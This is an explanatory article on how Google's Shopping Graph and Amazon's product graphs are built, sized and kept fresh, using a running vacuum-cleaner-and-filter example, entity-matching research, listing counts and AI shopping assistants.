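Google has better data on shoppers who are still deciding what to buy. A 2025 Morgan Stanley report cited by Reuters found that 57% of online shoppers begin researching products on Google, against 16% on Amazon. Google can see someone compare the Ostrel 40 with other brands, look for its filter and try three shops. It can also see searches for products that Amazon doesn't stock.

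Amazon does better once people know exactly what they want. In the same report, 41% of those searches began on Amazon, 23% on Google and 18% at Walmart. Amazon then sees whether the customer buys the product and whether they return it. If many customers return the OF-4 because it doesn't fit, something is probably wrong with the information on its page, which Google would have trouble learning from searches.

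The difference is only partial. Shops can report purchases to Google through its measurement tools, and Google has begun to offer checkout in AI Mode. When Shop Direct sends customers to another site, Amazon can't track whether they buy anything, according to Modern Retail. With Buy for Me, Amazon knows about the order it placed, but the shop handles returns, so Amazon might never learn that a customer received the wrong item.

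The table shows which sources are in use and which are only planned. For the World Product Graph, "not public" means the source may or may not be part of the plan.

| Source | How it can go wrong | Google, in use now | Amazon, in use now | World Product Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds and entries from sellers | Old price, wrong GTIN | Yes, through Merchant Center | Yes, for its own store and Shop Direct | Planned, from some retailers |
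| Data from brands and manufacturers | Outdated description | Yes, through Manufacturer Center | Yes, for its own store | Planned, from some brands |
| Crawling of other shops' pages | Removed product, wrong picture, wholesale price | Yes | Yes, for Shop Direct and Buy for Me | Planned, method and permission unclear |
| Page markup | Code and visible page disagree | Yes | Not public | Not public |
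| Reviews and ratings | Attached to the wrong product | Yes | Yes, including ratings from other shops' sites | Not public |
| Behaviour on the company's own site | Buying habit mistaken for a fit | Collected, but use in the Shopping Graph not public | Yes | Not public |

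## How scattered records become a product graph

Neither Google nor Amazon has published the full design of its product graph. Amazon's scientists have described two of its earlier product databases in detail, and Google explains a few of its steps in its instructions to merchants. Academic researchers have tested most of the other steps on public data. Their work shows how engineers can build a product graph from records in many sources, but Google and Amazon may do some of it differently.

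The records arrive as feeds, crawled pages and manufacturers' entries. Software puts them into the same form, groups the ones that might match and decides which describe the same product. It then fills in missing details, resolves conflicts between sources, links related products and repeats the work as new data comes in. The steps overlap because a late detail, such as a colour, can show that an earlier match was wrong.

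### Putting records into the same form

Shop B calls its vacuum cleaner "Ostrel 40, grey", while Shop C calls the same machine "OSTREL Model 40 stick vac". Normalising the records means rewriting them so that the same fact always looks the same. Software might separate the brand from the model, put both in lower case and replace "stick vac" with a standard product type:

| Shop | Brand | Model | Type | Colour | GTIN |
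|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ostrel | 40 | vacuum cleaner | unknown | vacuum cleaner's GTIN |
| B | ostrel | 40 | vacuum cleaner | grey | vacuum cleaner's GTIN |
| C | ostrel | 40 | vacuum cleaner | unknown | blank |
| C | ostrel | of-4 | filter | unknown | filter's GTIN |

Shop B's title doesn't mention that the product is a vacuum cleaner, so the software has to find that in the description or category. The G in Shop C's stock number, OST40G, could stand for green, but it may mean nothing, so it is safer to leave the colour cell empty.

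Real product titles are messy. In *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026) collected grocery product titles in which one source wrote "1L" and another "1lt". Some titles also contained offers such as "40+20 Free". Deleting the offer would tidy the title but might also remove the pack size.

A language model can do this rewriting. In an example from the same paper, the model turns "Sammy Galaxy S-Twenty Two Ultra" and a listing that starts with Samsung's part number into the same standard name. But the model may invent a detail. If it expanded OST40G to "Ostrel 40, green", every later step would treat the colour as fact.

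### Choosing which records to compare

The simplest way to find matches is to compare every record with every other. Each of *n* records has *n* − 1 possible partners, and each pair needs only one comparison, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The four Ostrel records make 6 pairs. A million records make about 500 billion pairs. If each comparison took a thousandth of a second, a single computer would need almost 16 years.

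Software therefore groups records that have something in common and compares only those within the same group, a step researchers call blocking. Suppose it divides the million records into 10,000 groups of 100. Each group contains 4,950 pairs, or 49.5 million in total. The same computer would finish comparing them in under 14 hours.

Two matching records are never compared if they fall into different groups. Grouping by GTIN puts Shop A's and Shop B's vacuum cleaners together but leaves out Shop C's, which has no GTIN. Grouping by brand includes all four Ostrel records, but a brand with 50,000 listings would make a group far too large to be useful.

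Newer systems often search for each record's closest candidates instead of sorting records into fixed groups. One kind of search looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It matches model numbers well but can miss a pair in which one shop writes "TV" and the other "television". Another kind turns each record into a list of numbers, with similar lists for records that have similar meanings. It can connect "PS5" with "PlayStation 5", but it also places the PlayStation 4 close to them.

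Karapiperis and colleagues compared search by words with search by meaning, using each to find matches between a set of 100,000 product records and another of 2 million. Keeping only the ten best candidates for each record in the smaller set reduced the possible pairs from 200 billion to a million. The search by words kept 71.5% of the true matches, the search by meaning 68.0%, and a combination of the two 72.1%. The search by words was also more than four times as fast as the search by meaning.

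The software had almost 200,000 times fewer pairs to compare, but it lost more than a quarter of the true matches before comparing any closely. In a smaller test, keeping 30 candidates per record instead of 10 raised the share of true matches retained from 83.9% to 87.9%, but the next step took more than twice as long.

### Deciding which records match

Software now compares each remaining pair. The vacuum cleaners from Shop A and Shop B have the same GTIN, so they are almost certainly the same product. Shop C's has the same brand and model, a similar price and no conflicting details, so it is probably the same product too. The OF-4 shares only the brand.

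Google has confirmed that it does part of this step by using the GTIN to connect a manufacturer's description with shops' listings. It has said much less about how it handles a listing like Shop C's. Amazon Science's *Ceres* mentions "entity linkage", another name for matching, among the company's projects.

Researchers measure the results by precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall, the share of true matches that the software finds. The Ostrel records contain three true matches: A with B, A with C, and B with C. Software that relied only on GTINs would report just the first, giving it 100% precision but 33% recall. Less cautious software might find all three but also match Shop C's vacuum cleaner with its filter, which would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 75%.

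The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and runs from 0 to 1. The cautious software scores 0.5 and the less cautious one about 0.86. The score gives equal weight to two kinds of mistake that can do very different amounts of harm, so scoring higher doesn't make the second one better for shoppers.

The false match in this example would list the Ostrel 40 as "from $20", the price of its filter, and most shoppers would notice the mistake. A false match with the similar Ostrel 30 would be worse, because the price would look plausible and the shopper might discover the mistake only when the wrong machine arrived. Reviews of the two machines would also get mixed up. Software usually treats X and Z as a match if X matches Y and Y matches Z, so a single wrong pair can merge dozens of listings for two different products.

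A missed match is harder for the shopper to see. If the software failed to recognise Shop C's vacuum cleaner as the Ostrel 40, somebody comparing prices after Shop C restocked would pay Shop B $165 without learning about the $159 offer. Shop C's listing would also become a separate product in the graph, without the main Ostrel 40 entry's "fits" link to the OF-4, so a shopper who started from that listing would not find the filter.

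### How well matching works

Christian Bizer's group at the University of Mannheim has done much of the public research on using language models for matching. One of its tests is WDC Products, a collection of listings from thousands of online shops. In the hardest version, 80% of the products are "corner cases", where listings for the same product look different or listings for different products look alike.

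In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023) tested six models on 1,248 pairs from that version, 259 of them true matches. The prompts included each product's brand, title, price and currency. The best model, GPT-4, reached an F1 score of 0.90 without any training examples. But results depended heavily on how the question was worded. GPT-4o mini scored 0.81 when asked whether two descriptions "refer to the same real-world product" and 0.21 when asked whether they "match". These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much better ones have replaced them.

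Corner cases remain difficult to match, and some pairs of records are so similar that even people disagree about them. *BEACON* (2026) tested matching with 20%, 50% and 80% corner cases and found that accuracy fell as the share rose. It reports that methods based on large language models may cope somewhat better than those based on smaller ones, but that no known method avoids the problem.

A bigger reason to be careful with the score of 0.90 is that somebody had already chosen the pairs in that test, and about one in five were true matches. A company building a product graph has to find the pairs first, and most of the candidates will be wrong. *Bridging the Gap between Reality and Ideality of Entity Matching* (2022) had already warned that tests with such a high share of true matches make matching software look much better than it is.

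The difference can be large. In their 2026 test, Karapiperis and colleagues ran the whole process on WDC Products, using the 200 billion possible pairs described above, and the best F1 score was 0.19. The software found about 70% of the true matches, but roughly eight out of nine matches it reported were false.

This result isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's. The researchers used a smaller matching model without training it for the task, and left large language models out of this part of the test because they would have cost too much. Where they did use large language models, the results were better. On two catalogues of about 1,100 records each, Google's small Gemma 4 model scored 0.87. On two noisier sets of about 12,000 grocery records, the best score was 0.67, from GPT-5. GPT-5 also missed most of the matches between a set of Amazon software listings and a set from Google, many of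 which had long descriptions and no model number.

Gemma took about 1,300 seconds to check roughly 5,400 pairs, or about a quarter of a second each. At that speed, a million pairs would take almost three days on the researchers' single modest graphics card. A large company could use thousands of faster cards, but it would also have billions of listings to check.

In *Labeling Training Data for Entity Matching Using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) tested a cheaper method. They had a large model, GPT-5.2, label sample pairs as matches or non-matches, then trained much smaller models on those labels. Labelling the training data for five benchmarks cost between $28 and $41, whereas they estimated that people would need 470 hours. The small models scored within two points, on a 100-point scale, of the same models trained on the benchmarks' own labels. Steiner and Bizer report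 that one of the small models, Ditto, was between 41.5 and 534 times as fast as a large model making every comparison.

*A Deep Dive Into Cross-Dataset Entity Matching*, which compared eight methods on 11 datasets, similarly found that small models with suitable training could perform as well as large ones at a tiny fraction of the cost. A company with billions of listings would have an obvious reason to use small models for most pairs and save its largest models for the difficult ones. It is not publicly known whether Google or Amazon does this.

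Labels from a language model may even be better than human ones. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026), matchers trained on GPT-5.2's labels beat those trained on human labels by 14 points on one pair of game databases, possibly because the human labels contained mistakes.

### Extracting attributes

Once the software has grouped the three vacuum cleaner listings, it can combine their details. Shop B supplies the colour and Shop A may supply the weight. Other details appear only within sentences, such as "runs for 45 minutes on a full charge", or in pictures, such as one showing a wall mount in the box.

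One way to extract product attributes is to train a model to label the words in a title. Given "Ben & Jerry's black cherry cheesecake ice cream", it should label "ice cream" as the product type and "black cherry cheesecake" as the flavour. The product type helps the model label the other words. In the title of an Ostrel vacuum cleaner, "40" is the model number, but in the title of a cordless drill it might be the voltage.

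Amazon used this approach in AutoKnow, the system that expanded its earlier product graph. *AutoKnow* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system identified new product types, determined which attributes applied to each, extracted missing values, removed suspicious ones and grouped synonyms. The resulting graph covered more than 30 million products in four departments (grocery, health, beauty and baby products) and contained over a billion facts.

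The accuracy varied widely. Online workers checked samples of 300 for each department and judged an average of 87.7% of the product types to be correct. The researchers then checked three common attributes in each department. On average, precision was 7.6 percentage points higher than in the original catalogue, and recall was 16.4 points higher. For one grocery attribute, recall rose from 1.4% to 81%, with a precision of 77%. But for one attribute of baby products, precision fell from 1.45% to 0.03%. The team blamed wrong product types and irrelevant values in the catalogue the software had learned from.

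AutoKnow did much better on eight combinations of product type and important attribute that had few possible values, such as yes or no, with precision averaging 95%. This is encouraging for questions like "Is it cordless?" but is weaker evidence about open-ended ones. For the common attributes, even the best result left about 21% of the values missing or wrong. Dong and colleagues wrote that Amazon's live system needed high accuracy, so they accepted lower recall to get better precision. A shopper would therefore be likely to find more missing values and fewer wrong ones than the samples suggest.

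AutoKnow also had an easier starting point than the World Product Graph would have, because it didn't have to match millions of listings from other shops.

Amazon's pages lacked many of the details even for Amazon's own goods. The AutoKnow team randomly sampled 22 combinations of product type and attribute and looked for the correct values. They found 71.3% of the values in the text on Amazon's product pages and another 3.8% in the pictures. The remaining 24.9% had to come from outside Amazon, for example from manufacturers' websites.

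Pictures may matter more for matching. The 2022 research that criticised the convenient tests used more than 120,000 records from a large Chinese shopping site and found that adding pictures improved matching significantly. For instance, pictures may show that two listings with nearly identical titles have different attachments.

Newer systems leave more of the design to language models. In *AutoPKG* (2026), one AI agent proposes a product type and another proposes attributes for that type. A third looks for their values in the product's title, description, specifications and pictures. The system merges duplicate proposals and filters out bad ones before adding anything to the graph. For the Ostrel 40, the second agent might suggest "running time" and "filter model", even if a standard list for vacuum cleaners didn't include them.

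### When sources disagree

Suppose Shops A and B both give the Ostrel 40's running time as 45 minutes, while Ostrel's website gives 40. A majority vote would favour 45, but Shop B may have copied Shop A's description, which would leave only one source for that figure. The manufacturer is more likely to know, although it has a reason to choose a flattering test.

The different prices at Shops A and B do not conflict, because each belongs to its own listing. The running time belongs to the product, so only one value can be right if the machines are identical. The software therefore has to determine whether a fact belongs to the listing or the product before it settles a conflict.

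Amazon said in about 2018 that its product graph team judged information partly by where it came from. In Amazon's example, a personal blog dates the film *Forrest Gump* to 1993, the film database IMDb dates it to 1994, and the software accepts IMDb's date. Under Google's simpler rule for prices, a shop's page can override its feed.

Sometimes a single source is wrong. AutoKnow's cleaning software compared each value with the product's description and type, and found a bag of pink mint chocolates whose flavour was listed as "Pink" and a baby blanket whose flavour was listed as "Color 1". It removed about 1.77 million values for two attributes across the four departments, at an estimated precision of 90%. If that estimate was right, roughly 177,000 of the removed values were correct.

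Different words for the same value cause similar problems. More than 90% of the synonyms AutoKnow identified for two attributes were correct, but one published example pairs "zero carb vanilla" with "zero cal vanilla". Both are vanilla flavors, but a shopper counting carbohydrates would want them kept separate.

Storing the source and date of every value, along with the original records, helps the software correct mistakes later. If Ostrel corrects its website, the software can replace the 40-minute value without changing the weight that came from Shop A. If the software has merged the Ostrel 30 and the Ostrel 40 by mistake, it can use the original records to separate them, which it could not do from the merged entry alone.

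### Linking the filter to the vacuum cleaner

The graph now has separate entries for the Ostrel 40 and the OF-4, but no link between them. The link could come from Google's related-product field, the parts list on Ostrel's website, or a phrase such as "fits Ostrel 40" in the filter's description.

To use the sentence, software has to recognise "Ostrel 40" as the name of another product, find the right entry for it and interpret "fits" as describing a spare part. Any earlier mistake carries over. If the Ostrel 40's entry also contained listings for the Ostrel 30, software using the link would recommend the OF-4 to people whose machines can't use it.

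Amazon has published a different way to find links that starts with shoppers' behavior. In *COSMO* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues took about 3.1 million pairs of products that customers had bought together and 1.9 million pairs of a search and a purchase, and asked a language model to explain each pair. For example, if somebody searched for shoes for pregnant women and bought slip-resistant shoes, a useful explanation would be that pregnant women need shoes that don't slip.

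Most of the raw explanations were poor. People judged a sample of 30,000, half about searches and half about products bought together. They found 44.3% of the explanations for searches plausible and 35.0% typical of why people buy the product. For products bought together, the figures were 14.5% and 9.0%, because the model usually gave a reason for buying only one of the two.

The team used those judgments to train software that filtered the explanations. The finished graph covered 18 categories and had 6.3 million entries and 29 million links. In an internal check of 5% of the human judgments, more than 90% were accurate, but the check didn't measure how many of the links were right. Amazon has since used COSMO to help shoppers narrow their searches.

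COSMO wouldn't reliably find a filter for the Ostrel 40. It could record that people buy filters to keep a vacuum cleaner working, which might help with a vague search. It has a "used with" link, but Yu and colleagues' example for it was "surface cover", a kind of product rather than a particular model.

### Why fit and variants are harder than price

A price belongs to one listing, and a mistake may last only until the software next checks the shop's page. To record that one product fits another, the software has to identify both correctly, and it may have no page to check the match against, because Shop A has no reason to mention a filter that it doesn't sell.

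A missing link is also ambiguous. If the graph doesn't link the Ostrel 40 to the OF-5, either the OF-5 doesn't fit or nobody has recorded that it does. Possible links far outnumber true ones. A thousand vacuum cleaners and a thousand filters make a million possible pairs, nearly all of them incompatible.

Similar descriptions don't reliably show that two records are for the same product. The grocery data collected by Karapiperis and colleagues includes Nivea sun sprays that differ only in their protection factor, 30 or 50+, and Lipton iced teas that differ only in flavour. The descriptions of the OF-4 and the OF-5 might differ only in the one digit that matters to the buyer.

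Variants add another difficulty, because shops disagree about what counts as one product. One standard test set has 1,082 records from one shop but 1,097 matches with another shop's catalogue. There are extra matches because one shop may have a single record for a product while the other, just as correctly, has a separate record for each colour or bundle.

Suppose Ostrel sells the 40 in grey and green, with a GTIN for each colour. Someone who wants a green one needs the colours listed separately, but a single entry is better for someone buying a filter, since the OF-4 fits both. A good graph therefore has an entry for the model and connects the two colours to it. It also needs to record which differences affect which filter fits. Colour doesn't, but the motor in an Ostrel 40 Plus might need a different filter.

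Ostrel's own website probably makes most of this clear. It might have one page for the Ostrel 40, with a button for each colour and a link to spare parts, and a separate page for the 40 Plus. A shop's feed can lose that structure when it lists every colour and part as a separate row. This may be why Amazon's plan, as reported in The Jerusalem Post, relies on learning how brands organise their products. In the AutoKnow team's sample, about a quarter of the values had to come from outside Amazon. This also suggests that Amazon needs outside information, though the sample was small and concerned attributes rather than fit.

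Every brand arranges its website differently, so software that works on Ostrel's site may misread another. One brand may put all sizes of a product on a single page, while another gives each size its own page. A brand is also unlikely to list a competitor's cheaper filter, and it may remove the page for an old machine just when its owners start to need parts.

### Keeping the graph up to date

The software can handle most updates without repeating every step. If Shop B cuts its price to $150, the software can replace one number in that shop's listing. If a fourth shop starts selling the Ostrel 40, the software compares the new record with only the closest product entries.

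Links based on shoppers' behaviour can change more slowly. Amazon updated the language model behind COSMO daily, but Yu and colleagues acknowledged that this was too slow for events such as flash sales. The delay matters less for links about why people buy winter coats.

A correct match can become wrong when a shop changes its page. Shop A might reuse its Ostrel 40 page for the new Ostrel 50 and keep the same web address and stock number. Software that updated only the price would then show the Ostrel 50's price for the Ostrel 40. To avoid this, the software has to repeat the matching whenever the title, model or GTIN changes.

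The link to the filter can also go out of date. If Ostrel redesigned the Ostrel 40 to take an OF-6 without changing the machine's name, the OF-4 would still fit every machine sold before the change. The graph would need to keep both links so that owners of older machines could find the right filter, and record which production dates each link covers.

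## How large and how fresh each database is

Google has published counts of the Shopping Graph's listings since 2021, and the latest is more than 60 billion. Amazon has given rough totals for its own store but none for the World Product Graph. All these figures come from the companies or from news sites repeating them, and no outsider seems to have checked them.

### Google's counts since 2021

When Google introduced the Shopping Graph in May 2021, it claimed over 24 billion listings from millions of merchants. Lilian Rincon, a senior director in Google's shopping business, gave the next count on 28 September 2022 in *9 new features and tools for easier shopping on Google*, putting the total at more than 35 billion, "up from 24 billion just last year" (Rincon, 2022).

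The figure had reached 45 billion by 15 October 2024, according to *Google Shopping's getting a big transformation* (Scott, 2024). It was more than 50 billion on 13 November 2025 (Srinivasan, 2025, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*). The current figure of over 60 billion first appeared on 19 May 2026, in Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026). Rijo reports that Heiko Hotz, who works on AI strategy at Google, repeated it on LinkedIn in late September. No higher figure seems to have come out by early December.

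Google probably rounds its listing counts down and updates them only occasionally, so they are better evidence of growth over five years than over a few months. It was still using the 50 billion figure on 7 April 2026, six weeks before it announced 60 billion. Growing by 10 billion listings in that time would mean gaining about 240 million a day, which seems suspiciously fast.

### What the count measures

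Google counts one shade of foundation at one Sephora store as a listing, so its total is larger than the number of products. In the same way, the three vacuum cleaner shops have four listings but only two products.

The gap can get much wider. Suppose Shop A is a chain with 50 branches, each of which stocks the Ostrel 40 in grey and green. By Google's definition, that makes 100 listings for one model of vacuum cleaner. If another chain of the same size starts selling it, the count rises by another 100, although there is no new product. The increase from 24 billion to 60 billion could therefore reflect more products, more shops, more branches or some mixture.

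Rijo explains that in Google's system for merchants, each colour of a product has its own record, and the stock and prices of different branches attach to that record without duplicating it. The record's identifier also includes a language, so a shop that describes the same vacuum cleaner in English and French may have two records for it. Google hasn't said whether its total counts only these records or the branches as well, or whether it includes out-of-stock entries such as Shop C's.

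Google also gets listings from both Merchant Center and the web. If it found Shop B's offer in both places, it would have to recognise the duplicate to avoid counting the listing twice.

Some of Google's pages use "products" where others use "listings". In a post for Indian readers, Google (2026) described the Shopping Graph as covering "more than 50 billion of the world's products". The Japanese version of the May announcement, *Universal Cart などショッピングをサポートする新たな機能の紹介* (Srinivasan, 2026), has over 60 billion products where the English version has product listings. Sixty billion distinct products would be about seven for every person alive, and only "listings" fits Google's foundation example.

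News sites have made the same substitution. Fast Company Middle East's *People shop on Google a billion times a day* refers to "Forty-five billion products". Deccan Herald (2026) went further and reported Google's hourly updates as "2 billion new products every hour". At that rate, a database of 50 billion products would double in 25 hours.

### How long a full round of updates would take

The number of listings Google refreshes each hour has grown much less than the database. In May 2023, the textile trade site Fibre2Fashion reported that Google was refreshing more than 1.8 billion of its 35 billion listings every hour. The figure was 2 billion in Fast Company Middle East's article about the October 2024 redesign of Google Shopping, and Srinivasan gave the same figure in November 2025. In January 2026, Pichai (2026) put it at "more than 2 billion" in *The AI platform shift and the opportunity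 ahead for retail*.

Google gave no refresh rate in its post announcing 60 billion listings. Rijo reports that later that month, at its advertising conference, Google Marketing Live, Google cited both the 60 billion listings and a rate of over 2 billion updates an hour. Hotz wrote only of "billions".

Dividing the number of listings by the hourly updates gives the time Google would need to update every listing once, if it took them strictly in turn:

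| Date | Listings | Updates an hour | Time for one full round | Share updated each hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 35 billion | 1.8 billion | about 19 hours | 5.1% |
| October 2024 | 45 billion | 2 billion | 22.5 hours | 4.4% |
| November 2025 | 50 billion | 2 billion | 25 hours | 4.0% |
| May 2026 | 60 billion | 2 billion | 30 hours | 3.3% |

On these figures, Google takes over 50% longer to update every listing once than it did in 2023. It would have to update about 3.1 billion listings an hour to get through them all as quickly as it did then.

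But "over 2 billion" could mean 2.1 billion or 2.9 billion. At 2.9 billion an hour, refreshing all 60 billion listings once would take about 21 hours, not much longer than in 2023. Google also tends to keep using a round number for years. It said in 2021 that people shopped across Google more than a billion times a day, and it repeated that figure in 2024 and 2026. The refresh rate may therefore have increased since Google started using the 2 billion figure.

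### Why this isn't the age of a listing

If Google updated its listings strictly in turn, the average time since a listing's last update would be 15 hours, and the longest would be 30 hours. Real updates are much less even, since some shops send each change immediately and others may not update a record until it nears its 30-day limit.

If Google updates one billion popular listings every hour, it has another billion updates an hour for the remaining 59 billion listings, so updating each of those once would take 59 hours. The Ostrel 40 might be in the first group and its filter in the second. In the extreme case, Google could update the same 2 billion listings every hour and never update the other 58 billion, and its published figure would still be true.

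Google hasn't said what counts as an update to the Shopping Graph. It could be a new price, a new review or a check that found nothing had changed. Such a check is useful because it confirms that the old price is still right, but a new review doesn't show whether a product is in stock.

A recent update doesn't guarantee a correct price either, because the shop may change it minutes later. But if Shop C has charged $20 for the filter all year, a three-week-old record of that price is still correct. The hourly total doesn't show how often Google checks a particular listing compared with how often its price changes, which is what matters to a shopper.

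### What Amazon has published

Amazon describes the size of its catalogue in two ways. On an undated page about personalised recommendations, it claims a selection of "over 300 million products". In its 2025 announcement of Buy for Me, it claimed "hundreds of millions of products", including 300 million available with fast, free Prime delivery. Amazon's *Explore our stores*, also undated, has nearly the same wording as the announcement.

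If the longer wording is right, the 300 million figure covers only the part of the catalogue that Prime members can have delivered free, and the whole catalogue is larger by an unknown amount. Amazon doesn't explain whether it counts a product sold in two colours once or twice.

These totals cover Amazon's own store but not Shop Direct. In March 2026, Amazon said Shop Direct had over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, which works out at about 250 products per merchant. Shop Direct is meant for goods that Amazon doesn't sell, so it should overlap little with the main catalogue. It may list some products more than once, since two merchants can sell the same product.

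No product count or planned refresh rate is public for the World Product Graph. The target is to cover "virtually every item for sale on Earth", according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, but no one has a reliable count of those items.

### Why 60 billion and 300 million don't compare

Google's figure of 60 billion is for listings, while Amazon's figure of 300 million is for products, or possibly only products with free Prime delivery. The 200-to-1 ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Google's database is 200 times the size of Amazon's catalogue.

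If all three shops in the example also sold through Amazon, Amazon's catalogue would need one page for the Ostrel 40, with three offers, and one for the filter. Google would count four listings and Amazon two products, although both databases covered the same goods. Including Shop A's 50 branches would take Google's count past 100, but Amazon's would stay at two, or three if it counted the colours separately.

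The ratio of Google's products to Amazon's depends on how many listings the average product has in the Shopping Graph. If the average were 200, Google's 60 billion listings would represent 300 million products, the same as Amazon's figure. An average of 20 would give 3 billion products, and an average of five would give 12 billion. Google hasn't published the average. It probably covers far more products than Amazon sells, because it takes in shops all over the web, but "200 times" is not an estimate of how many more, because it compares Google's listings with Amazon's products.

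Shopify began letting AI agents search over a billion products in October 2026, according to *Inside the agentic commerce shift*, a news tracker from Productsup, which sells feed software. That is more than three times Amazon's figure, but it raises the same difficulty. Shopify's merchants run separate shops, so the same vacuum cleaner could be counted many times.

The numbers of merchants are somewhat easier to compare. Both companies count outside shops whose goods they display. Google already had listings from "millions of merchants" in 2021, far more than the 400,000 Shop Direct had reached by 2026. But the Shop Direct figure excludes sellers in Amazon's own store, and a merchant can be anything from a department store to one person selling a few items.

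### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start with distinct products. Google wouldn't have to inspect all 60 billion listings to estimate the number. It could take a random sample, find *n*, the number of listings for each sampled listing's product, and calculate:

```
distinct products = total listings × average of 1/n
```

Each vacuum cleaner listing in the example counts as one third, because that product has three listings, and the filter's only listing counts as one. The average is one half, and half of four listings is two products. The estimate depends on good matching. If the software failed to match Shop C's vacuum cleaner to the other two, the estimate would be three products. Google and Amazon would also have to agree on whether grey and green versions count as one product or two.

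Even an accurate count of products wouldn't show what share of the goods on sale a database covers. Measuring that share would require a sample independent of both companies, such as goods picked at random from randomly chosen shops in several countries, to look up in both databases. The results should be separate for different kinds of goods, because a database that includes nearly every vacuum cleaner may lack most of their spare parts.

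The databases may also differ in how much they record about each product. Two databases could both include the Ostrel 40, one with only its name and price and the other also with its weight, running time and filter type. A test would check how many of the important attributes for each kind of product were present and correct. Amazon's AutoKnow team did a small version of this when it looked for missing values on a sample of Amazon's product pages, but Google hasn't published anything comparable.

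Relationships between products are the hardest part of these databases to count fairly. The total number of links is not very useful, because a graph such as Amazon's COSMO can have millions of links and still not show which filter fits a particular machine. A better test would take machines whose compatible parts are known, and measure how many of the correct links each database contains and how many of the links it records for those machines are false.

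Google may have more of this information than its merchant instructions suggest. Google said in May 2026 that Universal Cart, a shopping cart that works across different shops, would warn someone building a computer if the parts were incompatible. The warning could come from links stored in the Shopping Graph, or from Google's Gemini model comparing the parts' specifications at the time, in which case the graph might hold no such links.

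The last test compares the price each system shows with the price at checkout. A researcher would record the price shown, immediately add the item to the shop's cart, and record the price there, with delivery and tax listed separately. The sample needn't be large. If 95% of prices in a random sample of 1,000 listings were correct, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

Neither company has published the result of such a test. According to InternetUA, Amazon told Reuters that its assistant's answers are 97% accurate, but no definition of a correct answer is public. Rijo describes a July 2026 study by Productrise that comes closest to an independent measurement of Google's system, but it compared how many products AI Mode and ordinary search displayed and did not measure the database behind them.

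Outsiders would struggle to do much better, because they can't draw a random sample from the Shopping Graph. They can only search it and see the results Google shows. Those results probably favour popular products from large shops, which are also likely to have the freshest prices. A test based on those results could therefore make the database look more accurate than it is.

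## How search and AI assistants use the data

Shoppers reach both companies' product data through search pages and AI assistants. Suppose the owner of an Ostrel 40 asks each company, "Which filter fits my vacuum cleaner, and where is it cheapest?" In the example so far, only Shop C sells the OF-4 filter, for $20. Suppose that a new Shop D now sells it for $17 and Amazon for $22.

The question leaves out the vacuum cleaner's model, so the assistant has to ask for it or find it elsewhere, such as in the shopper's past orders.

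Answering takes five steps, from interpreting the question to buying the filter. The companies have described parts of each step in public, but outsiders have to infer the rest:

| Step | Google, documented | Google, inferred | Amazon, documented | Amazon, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | AI Mode accepts questions in everyday language | Software splits the question into a machine, a part and a price | Search looks for the intent behind the words, and a router picks an AI model | Past orders may show which machine the shopper owns |
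| Retrieve records | AI Mode and Gemini use the Shopping Graph | Fit may come from a stored link, a web page or the model's training | The assistant uses listings, reviews, customers' questions and answers, and some web pages | Fit may come from a stored link or from a sentence in a review |
| Rank the results | Criteria for AI Mode not public | Stock, reviews and outside articles probably count | Reviews, price, stock, delivery speed, returns and shopping history count | The weight of each is unknown |
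| Write the answer | The layout changes to suit the question | Gemini probably copies prices from the records | The model writes from the retrieved text | It may add general knowledge from its training |
| Buy | Google can pay on the shop's site once the shopper confirms | How Google picks the seller it puts first | The assistant can fill a cart or buy at a set price | How it picks between similar products |

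### Google's results, AI Mode and Gemini

If the owner types "Ostrel 40 filter" into Google's ordinary search box, the results will probably include a row of product cards, each showing a picture, price and shop. Clicking a card opens a panel of other sellers, some of them cheaper, according to PPC Land's *AI Mode shows the same products 21.6% more expensive, Productrise finds* (2026). Ordinary search therefore answers "Where is it cheapest?" fairly well, as long as the shopper opens the panel. The shopper mostly has to check whether the filter fits by comparing part numbers or visiting Ostrel's website.

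AI Mode tries to answer both halves at once. According to Srinivasan, it combines text and pictures with prices, reviews and stock. A search comparing moisturisers might return a table that includes reviewers' comments on how each feels on the skin, while a search for "cozy sweaters" might return mostly pictures. For the filter, a good answer would name the OF-4, link to a page that confirms the fit, and list Shop D at $17 and Shop C at $20.

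Google hasn't explained how AI Mode determines that a part fits. It may use the optional related-product field, if a shop has filled it in, or the parts list on Ostrel's website. Gemini, the AI model behind the answer, might also rely on its training, which would be the riskiest source for an obscure part number.

The Gemini app has used the same product data for shopping questions since November 2025, when Google made the feature available to all American users. A conversation may start with a complaint that a vacuum cleaner has lost suction and turn to its filter several messages later.

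An owner who doesn't know the model can search with a photograph using Google Lens, the company's image search tool. A picture of the label on the machine would help most. A picture of the old filter might match both the OF-4 and the OF-5 if they look alike.

### How many products AI Mode shows

AI Mode shows far fewer products than ordinary search. Productrise, which sells software for tracking products' visibility on Google, compared the two over 21 days in July 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that Productrise ran more than 100,000 shopping searches, each in both on the same day and without personalisation, and tracked over two million listings. The searches covered only the United States and Britain.

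Ordinary search returned at least one product for about 88% of the searches, and AI Mode for about 23%. When there were any products, ordinary search showed 22.5 on average and AI Mode 4.3. Multiplying each pair of figures gives the average number of products per search:

```
ordinary search:  0.88 × 22.5 = 19.8
AI Mode:          0.23 ×  4.3 =  1.0
```

AI Mode showed an average of one product, compared with 19.8 in ordinary search, which gives Productrise's headline figure of about 95% fewer products. Most of the gap arises because AI Mode usually showed no products. For "neck cream", ordinary search displayed a row of creams to buy, while AI Mode wrote a few paragraphs with links to reviews. That may be a reasonable answer for somebody who hasn't chosen a cream yet, but it is bad for shops that sell neck cream.

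The study shows that having a record in the Shopping Graph gives a shop little assurance that AI Mode will display it. It doesn't show that the Shopping Graph is smaller than Google claims, or that AI Mode can reach only 5% of it. The same database feeds both kinds of search, so the gap probably comes from how Google chooses what to display. Productrise didn't test whether the records were up to date or correct.

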